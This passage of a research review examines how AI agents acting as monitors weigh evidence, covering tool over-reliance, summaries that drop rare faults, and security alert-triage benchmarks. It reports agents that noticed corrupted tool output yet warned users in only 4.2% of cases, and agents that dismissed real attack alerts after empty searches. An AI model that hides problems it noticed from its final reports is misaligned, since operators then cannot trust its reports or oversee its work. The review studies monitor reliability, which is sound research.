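| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.709 | 0.351 |
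| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.403 | 0.515 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 | 0.109 |

All 11 models overreacted in the stable condition and underreacted in the unstable one, as system neglect predicts. They also reacted less than people in both conditions, which put them closer than people to the rational forecast when demand was stable but further from it when demand was changing.

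GPT-4, Qwen and DeepSeek distinguished between the two conditions even less than people did (last column), so their small errors in the stable condition seem to come from reacting weakly to everything. This suggests that they were not more rational than people in this experiment, although Zhang and colleagues describe the models as generally more rational in tasks with a single decision-maker. If demand jumped to a new level and stayed there, GPT-4 would need seven observations to adjust as far as the rational forecaster does after one. A monitor that adjusted this slowly would keep treating the failures from a bad release as a run of bad luck. The experiment did not include any reasoning models.

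A study of stock orders seems to show the opposite problem. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 8B run a shop for 15 rounds, ordering stock before they knew the demand. In the main version, the prompt said that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Demand in one round therefore didn't help predict demand in the next, and the best order stayed the same until the cost changed. The models adjusted their orders anyway. The table shows how often they moved their next order towards the latest demand after their largest misses, meaning the quarter of rounds in which their order was furthest from demand. The range covers two versions of the experiment, one that started with the high profit margin and one that started with the low margin.

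| | Moved towards the latest demand |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83–100% |
| GPT-4 | 86–93% |
| Llama 8B | 69–75% |
| People | 17–38% |

Most people left their order unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so each of the models' percentages rests on few decisions. The measure also exaggerates how much the models chased demand. After an unusually high order, both the next order and the latest demand are likely to be lower, so orders that varied at random would move towards demand more than half the time. But GPT-4's written reasons suggest that some of the chasing was real, since it described small changes in demand as new trends. When the prompt included the formula for the best order, GPT-4o used the answer and stopped adjusting, while GPT-4 sometimes did worse.

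The two experiments can be reconciled because Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the reaction, while the newsvendor figures show its direction. A model that takes a small step after every surprise has a low α but still moves towards the latest demand every time. GPT-4, which was tested in both experiments, fits this description. A monitor that behaved this way would change its estimate after every log line and still be slow to recognise a real fault.

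### A lesson from bad luck

Many agents write notes on what they learned from a task and read them before the next one. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a note against repeating it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such notes change later decisions, using 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices.

Each task had two tools with the same cost. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the main comparison, an agent had used the better tool, which had failed with a temporary error. A model read an account of this run and wrote a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

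One failure should hardly matter after a long record. In one sample prompt, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%. Switching then makes sense only if there is more than a 28% chance that the better tool has stopped working, and according to the prompt, both tools were operational.

With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When the memory held an irrelevant fact instead, they did so 0.4% of the time, even though they had still read about the failure. Like the copied alarm in the payment service example, the lesson added no new evidence, because the models already had the log and the result.

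The lesson had an effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the last run had succeeded, models given the same lesson chose the worse tool just 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki did not test a note that recorded the failure without giving advice, so it is unclear whether the advice caused the worse choices or whether reading about the failure twice was enough.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after such a lesson, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 28% of the time and Qwen 3.8 Max 39%. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In another task, Qwen's lesson sensibly advised trying the other tool in the same run if the first one failed, but in the next session Qwen applied this to a new run and started with the worse tool.

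Some of this switching may have been reasonable caution. In the half of the tasks where the log described failures as independent one-off events, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, where a model could suspect a continuing fault, it raised the rate by 18 points. But models given the irrelevant fact rarely showed this suspicion, so it must have come from the lesson.

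Chance successes did not have the same effect, as models then chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures, and those for failures tell the model to work out what went wrong, even if the failure was due to chance. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both outcomes, with the option of recommending no change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4 much, and Nakayashiki tested them only on chance failures. They might also stop an agent from learning when a tool has really broken.

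Agents can also misjudge their notes when they score them by what happened after they used them. *MemTrial* (2026) found that agents managing investments gave lessons credit when the market rose, and that this credit had almost no relation to whether the lessons had helped. A monitoring agent that scored its notes this way would rate "ignore this alarm" highly, because nearly every alarm it ignored would be false.

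### What a summary loses

An agent can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context, and models become less accurate as the context fills up. Agents therefore replace older parts of the record with a summary, which is called compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), this is now routine and happens well before the context is full. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses a common arrangement that keeps a summary of the past and an exact copy of the last few steps. The simpler alternative, truncation, drops the oldest entries.

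A monitor with a truncated record has the same problem as an operator who has watched only briefly. If the payment monitor keeps only the last 100 windows, those windows contain no faults 90% of the time, and otherwise they show a fault rate at least ten times too high.

A summary can understate or overstate the failures in a record. *KVMem* (2026) explains that this can happen because a summary is shorter than the record, so two different records can have the same summary. A reader then can't use the summary to answer questions about how the records differ. For example, "The service ran normally this week" might describe a week with no faults or a week with two.

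Suppose the monitor starts with a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a mean of 1 in 1,000, and sees two faults in a week of 2,016 windows. Its estimate should be 3/3,016, or about 1 in 1,000. If the summary omits the faults but keeps the number of windows, the estimate falls to 1 in 3,016. If it keeps both faults but includes only 100 of the windows, the estimate rises to 3/1,100, or about 1 in 367. Either summary could look accurate to an operator, since everything in it happened.

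Research on other kinds of documents suggests that models often omit rare details when they summarize. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of long legal cases and found that models did worst on rare items such as settlements, which appeared in 8 of 100 cases. Going through the documents in chunks recovered many of the missing details. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that summaries of opinions strengthen the majority view and weaken the minority one. Summaries of monitoring logs may play down rare failures in the same way, since most entries are normal.

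A summary can also overstate a failure by adding an unconfirmed explanation. If the agent writes "timeout, probably a database fault", a later summary may drop the "probably" and record the guess as fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking whether each entry comes from either a tool's output or earlier memory, and removing reasoning that comes from neither.

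Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how much influence recent events lose when they are summarised. Their agent used the model MiniMax-M3 to carry out tasks in simulated apps. At many points they sampled its next action 24 times with the full record, and again with recent events copied exactly, summarised or left out. In each case they measured how far its choices differed from those it made with the full record, where 0 means no difference.

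| Recent events | Difference from full record |
|---|---|
| Copied exactly | 0.149 |
| Summarised | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

By this measure, summarising recent events removed about 60% of the effect that an exact copy had. The agent also became more likely to attempt actions that the app blocked. On its first action after a compaction, it averaged 0.108 more blocked or failed actions than with the unsummarised events. Min and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from information missing from the summary and how much from the agent not using information that was there.

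Truncation did as well as summarising, or slightly better, except when the context was very small. At the smallest size, the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation. But this agent could look up old information again in the apps. A monitor has the same advantage only if it can search the original log and has a reason to, and a summary that omits the fault doesn't provide one.

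A running count of faults and windows would avoid some of these errors. If the failure rate is constant, the Beta update needs only those two numbers. Detecting a change in the rate also requires knowing when the faults happened. In the earlier example, a new release has a 1 in 200 chance of being bad, and a bad release raises the fault rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Suppose the week's record shows two faults in 2,016 windows, and engineers installed the release ten windows ago. The probability that the release is bad is 96% if both faults came after it was installed and 0.2% if both came before.

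## Do agents discount reports from unreliable tools?

Agents mostly discount reports from unreliable tools too little. In most tests, information about how often a tool or source is wrong barely changes how much a model relies on it. But deferring to a tool is often correct, and nearly all these tests study wrong answers to questions rather than alarms about rare failures.

The strength of a report as evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which depends on the tool that produced it. Suppose the payment service's detector deteriorates, so that it still catches 99% of faults but goes off in 10% of normal windows instead of 1%, with no change in the wording of its alarms. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 99 to 9.9, and the probability of a fault after an alarm falls from 9% to 1%. The agent now sees about 200 false alarms a week instead of 20, along with the same two real ones.

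If the agent doesn't know the detector's false-positive rate, an alarm is also evidence about that rate. Suppose rates of 1% and 10% are equally likely. A detector with the 10% rate goes off about nine times as often, so a single alarm raises the probability that the detector has that rate from 50% to 90%. The probability of a fault is then 1.8%.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. A detector that never goes off is 99.9% accurate, because only 0.1% of windows contain a fault.

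### Stating how accurate a source is

The most direct test comes from Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, questions with four possible answers and a prediction from an outside source. The prompt stated the probability r that the source was right, and explained that it otherwise chose evenly among the three wrong answers. The likelihood ratio for the predicted answer is therefore

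r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1 and the prediction should have no effect. Below 25%, it should count against the predicted answer.

Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when its source had a stated accuracy of 0%. Gemma's rate of choosing that answer rose from 49% to 73%, and Qwen's from 49% to 79%, though both should have fallen to zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.9 to the log-odds of choosing that answer, but it added 1.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma. The models could move away from an answer when a professor in the prompt rejected it outright, but they didn't infer that an answer must be wrong if its source is always wrong.

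Guo and colleagues tested only small models, because they needed hundreds of samples per question. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, showed it a figure attributed to a named news site, and asked again. When the same figure came from two sites, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

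The models' ignorance of the sites explains only part of this. When the researchers asked the models to rate each site's reliability first, the ratings correlated with published ones at 0.41, and the size of the models' updates correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. The published ratings rank the sites but don't give error rates, so they can show which site should count for more, but not how much more.

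### Wrong answers from normal tools

Agents get most of their information from their own tool calls. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the output of three tools and tested 14 models. The first tool was web search, where they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The second was another language model that summarised documents, and they changed one main claim in each summary. The third ran code for arithmetic problems, and they multiplied its output by a factor that changed the number's size and sometimes its sign.

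| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the wrong output | Adopted it on questions answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 55% | 68% | 56% |
| Document summaries | 29% | 40% | 27% |
| Code execution | 85% | 36% | 34% |

Stronger models also adopted wrong search answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of them, and 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly by themselves.

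The models often noticed that something was wrong. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the cases where they then answered with the wrong code output. In 73% and 64% of these cases, they had also written down the correct value. But across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that used corrupted output included a warning to the user. So an operator who reads only a monitor's final report would miss most of the problems the monitor noticed.

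In the arithmetic task, whether models accepted a number depended more on its source than on its content. Six models adopted 40% of the wrong outputs from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. Instructions may explain some of this difference, since the agents with the tool had been told to use it.

### When deference is correct

An agent can't check everything its tools return, and some of the adoption in these experiments was reasonable. Suppose a model's own answer is right with probability m and the tool's with probability s, their errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the alternatives. If the two disagree, the odds that the tool is right and the model wrong, against the reverse, are

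[s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − m) / m].

These odds are above 1 whenever s is greater than m, so an agent that has to choose between the two answers should choose the tool's answer if the tool is more reliable than the agent.

If web search is right 95% of the time and the model 55% of the time, the odds favour search by about 16 to 1 when they disagree, and still by about 2 to 1 on a question where the model is 90% sure of its own answer. Yang and colleagues didn't warn the agents that the search results were corrupt, so an agent with a correct belief about ordinary search engines would often have adopted the wrong answer. A fair reference posterior for this experiment needs the model's confidence on each question and the search tool's usual error rate. The model's accuracy without tools gives a rough estimate of its confidence, but the prompts in the main experiment don't include an error rate for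 search.

Agents also accepted some outputs that they should have recognized as wrong. In another version, the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the German chancellor, and the agents adopted such values 13% of the time. In the arithmetic task, a reversed sign should have shown that the output was wrong, since two positive numbers can't have a negative product. On problems they could solve unaided, models adopted about half of the wrong outputs that had the correct sign. They adopted 34% of wrong outputs overall, which implies that they adopted about one in six of those with the sign reversed.

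Reliability labels are a better test because they give the models s directly. Yang and colleagues attached a score to each search result and told six models to consider it. The models adopted 73.7% of wrong answers scored 0.95 and 71.5% of those scored 0.10. At s = 0.10 and m = 0.55, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the model's own answer. An answer with a 10% chance of being right may still be the best guess when a model has no idea, but these models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without search. If they had kept those correct answers, they would have adopted at most about 47% of the wrong answers from search.

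GPT-OSS-20B accounted for more than half of the average drop from the unlabelled rate of 75.4%. Its adoption rate fell from 81% to 69% with a reliability score of 0.10, but it also fell to 73% with a score of 0.95. The instruction to think about reliability apparently mattered more than the score.

### Can prompts or training make agents more selective?

Yang and colleagues also tried three instructions on the same six models. Every column of the table except the last gives the share of wrong outputs that the models adopted.

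| Instruction | Web search | Document summaries | Code execution | Accuracy with correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Asking the model to compare search results with its own knowledge stopped it from adopting a wrong result in 7.8 of every 100 corrupted searches, but lost 3.3 correct answers per 100 sound ones. Even if the model answered correctly every time it avoided a wrong result, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only when at least 30% of searches were wrong. Extra checking caused no such loss of accuracy, but it uses more tool calls, and a second call helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's error.

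Training did little better. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train three models to prefer responses that resisted a corrupted result. In the model that improved most, adoption of corrupted results fell from 83.1% to 78.4%, but accuracy also fell by 1.7 points when the results were correct. Rewarding correct answers under both sound and corrupted results reduced adoption in one model and raised it in the other two. Training on examples of successful runs made all three models less accurate when the results were correct.

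### Copying a classifier

Agents can follow a tool's predictions almost completely. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had agents sort scientific papers into 40 subjects with the help of a classifier that used the citations between papers. Qwen2.5 7B gave the classifier's answer about 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 60% for the 1.5-billion one. The stronger models deferred more, but all three are small, and agreement barely rose between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

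Most of this deference was sensible. The classifier was right on 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its subject, while the 7B model without tools was right on 16% to 42%. Two other 7B models, Mistral and OLMo, followed the classifier only 53% and 60% of the time and were right on 32% and 36% of papers, compared with 49% for the classifier alone.

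The Qwen agent could request a useful warning, a separate score indicating when the classifier was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases its only tool call was to get the predicted subject. To compute a reference posterior, one would start from the classifier's measured accuracy at each level of confidence and warning score, then update on the text of the paper.

Wang and Vemuri estimate how much accuracy the 7B agent loses by deferring. They compare it with an ideal selector, which picked the right answer whenever any of three agents had found it. The selector's accuracy across the papers was 12 to 22 percentage points higher. No real agent could have gained that much, because the selector used the correct subjects to choose among answers, and one of its three agents had a lookup tool that the others lacked. The best selection rule based on signals available at the time recovered at most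 about a third of the difference.

### Bad results compared with no results

A useless report should not change an agent's beliefs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by keeping the agent and prompt the same and varying whether search returned correct pages, nothing, or off-topic paragraphs. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, they scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, they measured the percentage of correct labels.

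| Task and model | Correct pages | No results | Off-topic paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

The score with no results is a fair reference for the last column. An off-topic paragraph is about equally likely whatever the answer is, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agent should do as well as it does with nothing. (An empty result can mislead too, if an agent takes it as evidence that nothing happened.)

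Wrong beliefs probably don't fully explain the low scores. When given off-topic paragraphs, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have kept searching when it could have answered from memory. A monitor with a broken log search could get stuck searching in the same way.

Qwen scored 9.5 when the search returned relevant-looking pages that lacked the answer, and 39.1 when only the first result was misleading and later ones were sound. The score with no results is too strict a standard for judging the 9.5, because an agent with no reason to distrust the search tool should give a relevant-looking page some weight.

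Expressing doubt didn't protect Qwen, whose failed runs contained more hedging in the first step than its successful ones. Explicitly warning the agent that the tool might be unreliable helped only modestly. A filter that rejected nearly all the corrupted results also had a limited effect, because the agent then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. A monitor given the failure rate is in a better position, because if it rejects a report from a broken detector, it can fall back on a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is right for an ordinary window.

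### Learning from a tool's record

An agent often has to estimate a tool's error rate from experience. Suppose the detector's documentation gives a false-positive rate of 1%, but the agent has seen ten false alarms in 100 normal windows. If the documentation deserves as much weight as 100 windows of experience, the agent's estimate should rise to 11/200, or 5.5%, and an alarm means a 1.8% chance of a fault. If it deserves as much weight as 10,000 windows, the estimate should stay near 1.1%, and an alarm means an 8% chance of a fault.

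Language models don't assign this kind of weight consistently. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open-weight models evidence about a coin and measured how many new tosses it took to match the weight of their existing belief. After 64 tosses, that number should be 64. It was between 20 and 53 when the models saw the tosses listed one by one, and between 9 and 151 when they saw only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range narrowed to 58–67 for both formats.

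The agent also has to keep track of which tool sent which report. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared ways of storing contradictory claims, in a simulation without a language model. When every claim had the same reliability rating, Bayesian updating scored 67 out of 100, slightly worse than keeping the latest claim. When each claim had its own accurate rating, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the latest claim scored 74.

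*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) examines whether agents act correctly on a partner's record. Its 324 scenarios each include three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or pay for protection. The prompt gives every probability and cost, so the best action can be calculated exactly.

In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being good at a type of job. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%. A success raises the probability that the partner is good to 87.5%, and a failure lowers it to 25%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability to good or poor at random, which changes these probabilities to 72.5% and 35%. The last job therefore has a 73.5% chance of succeeding after an earlier success and 51% after a failure. A failed job costs 12 and a guaranteed backup costs 3.5, so the agent should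 delegate after a success, when the expected cost of delegating is 3.18, and buy the backup after a failure, when it is 5.88.

GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the other six did so in 57% to 82%. Chu and Huang also showed the models 36 pairs of partner histories. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their decision in every pair, but sometimes chose the wrong action. In one pair, Gemini and Sonnet bought extra protection after a success, when none was worthwhile, and the most expensive kind after a failure. Sonnet also bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price.

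Some of these errors are better explained by models choosing badly given their beliefs than by the beliefs being wrong. Chu and Huang repeated the test in 24 scenarios with the correct posterior in the prompt. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong that it had previously got right.

### From wrong answers to rare alarms

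The rule for deferring to a tool gives a different result when failures are rare. Before an alarm, the payment monitor can be 99.9% sure that a window is normal, so m is 0.999. The detector is right in 99% of windows, so s is 0.99. The formula then gives the same 9% chance as before that an alarm is real. A monitor that accepted every alarm would be wrong in 1% of windows. One that ignored every alarm would be wrong in 0.1%, but it would miss every fault.

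An agent would therefore be wrong most of the time if it accepted alarms as readily as the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment accepted search results. But it may not, because a search result answers a question the agent has to answer somehow, while an alarm can lead to further checks, and the models in Chu and Huang's scenarios often checked too readily. Their benchmark includes nine scenarios about responding to alarms, but its worked example starts from a 70% chance that the partner is good, so it isn't a case of rare failure.

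Adoption rates also can't distinguish a 9% chance of a fault from a 1% chance, because "no fault" is the more likely answer in both cases. Guo and colleagues measure the size of the shift in log-odds, which does capture the difference. By this measure, Qwen 3.5 2B responded to stated accuracy about a quarter as strongly as it should have. Suppose a monitor correctly estimates a 9% chance of a fault after an alarm, and the detector's false-positive rate then rises from 1% to 10%. If the monitor responded as weakly as Qwen did, it would lower its estimate to about 5%, when the correct figure is 1%.

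## What do alert-triage trials show about agents on watch?

Security alert triage is the closest practical test of an agent on watch. Intrusion detectors raise alerts, nearly all of them harmless, and someone has to decide which to investigate. In trials, agents dismissed many alerts that came from real attacks, often after searches that found nothing and provided almost no evidence. A redesigned agent missed far fewer attacks on the same benchmark, but most of its warnings would be false if only 1 in 1,000 alerts came from a real attack.

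### Rare intrusions and good detectors

Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that write a million log records a day, including about ten records from each of two intrusions. If ten records count as one event, the prior probability that an event is an intrusion is 2 in 100,000, one-fiftieth of the payment service's prior.

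With a prior this low, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives these examples:

| Intrusions detected | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

At Axelsson's site, the payment service's detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

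Because 99.998% of events at such a site are harmless, the absence of an alarm looks reassuring however bad the detector is. Axelsson also suspected that security officers would learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

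*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports that security teams now receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites industry reports in which 40–45% of alerts are false, and academic work in which the figure approaches 99%. In the first stage of triage, an analyst or an agent either escalates an alert to a more senior analyst or closes it, and a closed alert may never be looked at again.

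### Five ways to organise an agent

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH to test agents at this first stage. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-step attack, through ordinary security software and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. An agent started with one alert, chose which searches to run on the logs, and then dismissed or escalated the alert.

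They compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 54% |
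| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 70% |

Even the best approach missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It was also the simplest, and used about 5,000 tokens per alert, compared with 33,000 for the worst. Direct-Prompt very rarely escalated alerts, and its scores imply only one false alarm in 1,022 harmless alerts.

The evidence needed to recognize an attack was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five approaches. Three attack alerts matched a harmless log line except for the time and a process number, so a few misses may have been unavoidable.

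### What an empty search is worth

In many of the missed attacks, the agent's searches had returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, and 30% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records.

In ALERT-BENCH, investigations of harmless alerts and of attacks were about equally likely to find nothing. Across the five approaches, 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts (18.3%) found no records and ended in dismissal, as did 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8%). These counts leave out the few investigations that found no records but ended in escalation. Including them would still give a likelihood ratio between about 1.0 and 1.1, so an agent that found nothing should have kept the estimate it had after reading the alert.

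The agents seem instead to have treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of this drop may occur because attacks that leave few traces produce more empty searches and are also harder to recognise. An agent could also interpret an empty search correctly and still dismiss the alert because it expects nearly all alerts to be harmless. In this benchmark, 18% of alerts were real, which is enough to justify escalation if a missed attack is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless escalation. The most natural explanation is that the agents misjudged how likely a real attack is to produce empty searches, but dismissals alone can't prove this.

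In other cases silence is strong evidence. Suppose a search would find something in a share s of real failures and a share h of false alarms. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is then

(1 − s) / (1 − h).

The table applies this to the payment service after an alarm, when the probability of a fault is 9%. The search rates are invented.

| Search that finds nothing | s | h | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault |
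|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error log of the right server | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| The same log, with a 20% chance that the query names the wrong server | 76% | 4% | 0.25 | 2.4% |
| Empty log of the wrong server | 0% | 0% | 1 | 9% |
| Maintenance record that would explain the alarm | 0% | 80% | 5 | 33% |

The first search justifies closing the alert, because a real fault would almost certainly have left an error in that log. A small doubt about the query makes the result much weaker evidence. The agent could remove that doubt by checking that the query finds a known event, but not by repeating the query. In the last row, finding nothing makes a fault *more* likely, because the agent was looking for an innocent explanation.

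A failed search is different from an empty one. An agent that can't reach the monitoring data has no basis for reporting "no outage". *ALERT-BENCH* logged the two separately in each investigation, so the figures above come from searches that ran successfully. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents in companies label each piece of evidence as found, empty, failed or out of date. Whether an empty result counts as a "no" then depends on how much the source covers.

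*GroundEval* (2026) tests this with questions such as whether anybody wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it also looked where the report would be. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested what agents do when a record they need is unavailable. The agents reacted more to a requester's claim that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory than to the record's absence alone. The experiment measured actions, so it can't show how the agents interpreted the absence.

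### Second thoughts without new evidence

Two of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH review their own decision before they finish. In both cases the review did more harm than good.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 79 | 132 |

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly did the reverse, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

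In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new record. A second look at the same evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as a copied alarm does. It can still correct a misreading, so a reversal isn't always a mistake, but most of the original readings here were right. He et al. found that models usually became more attached to their first view as they reasoned. The reviews in ALERT-BENCH show that a prompt to look for errors can make a model less attached to it.

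The agents also made little extra effort before dismissing an alert, which closed it for good. They ran between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. In four of the five approaches, searches before a dismissal were less likely to have returned anything than searches before an escalation.

### A stricter standard for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues used these results to design AIDA, a system that divides the work between several agents. The Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a decision. The Adversary then looks for weaknesses in that decision, using the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

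AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It retrieved at least one record for every attack alert, although some searches returned nothing.

Most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from the Strategist, not from the debate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, but only to dismiss harmless alerts. In a test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. The other agents reduced the false alarms from five to one.

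The Strategist's instructions probably helped. They describe a missed attack as much worse than a needless escalation, which affects when the agent should act as well as what it should believe. They also warn that an alert may be the only sign of scanning or reconnaissance, where an attacker looks for weak points, so finding nothing else doesn't make the alert harmless. This is correct about the likelihood ratio of an empty search, and it suits the benchmark unusually well because 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from some kind of scanning. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the wording may help less elsewhere.

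AIDA's performance also depended on the underlying model. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, it did as well on the 300 alerts as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts. With Gemma 4 31B, it caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms.

### From the benchmark to the field

In ALERT-BENCH, 95% of AIDA's escalations were real attacks. That figure depends on the benchmark's share of attacks, which was 18%. AIDA escalated 96.9% of attack alerts and 1.2% of harmless ones, so an attack alert was about 83 times as likely to be escalated as a harmless one. If 1 in 1,000 alerts came from an attack and these two rates stayed the same, the odds that an escalated alert was real would be 83 to 999, a probability of about 8%.

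The same calculation works for other agents. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, of which 60% were attacks they had re-enacted in real cloud accounts. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. They estimate that human analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

| Agent | Attack alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Escalations that are real, in the benchmark | Escalations that are real, if attacks are 1 in 1,000 |
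|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 59.6% | 0.1% | 99% | 38% |
| AIDA | 96.9% | 1.2% | 95% | 8% |
| Begimher and colleagues' agent | 97.1% | 26.6% | 84% | 0.4% |

Agents that look similar in the second-to-last column differ in the last one. The figures in the last column are uncertain, especially for Direct-Prompt, which raised only one false alarm. Its actual false-positive rate could be 0.5%, which would lower its figure from 38% to about 11%.

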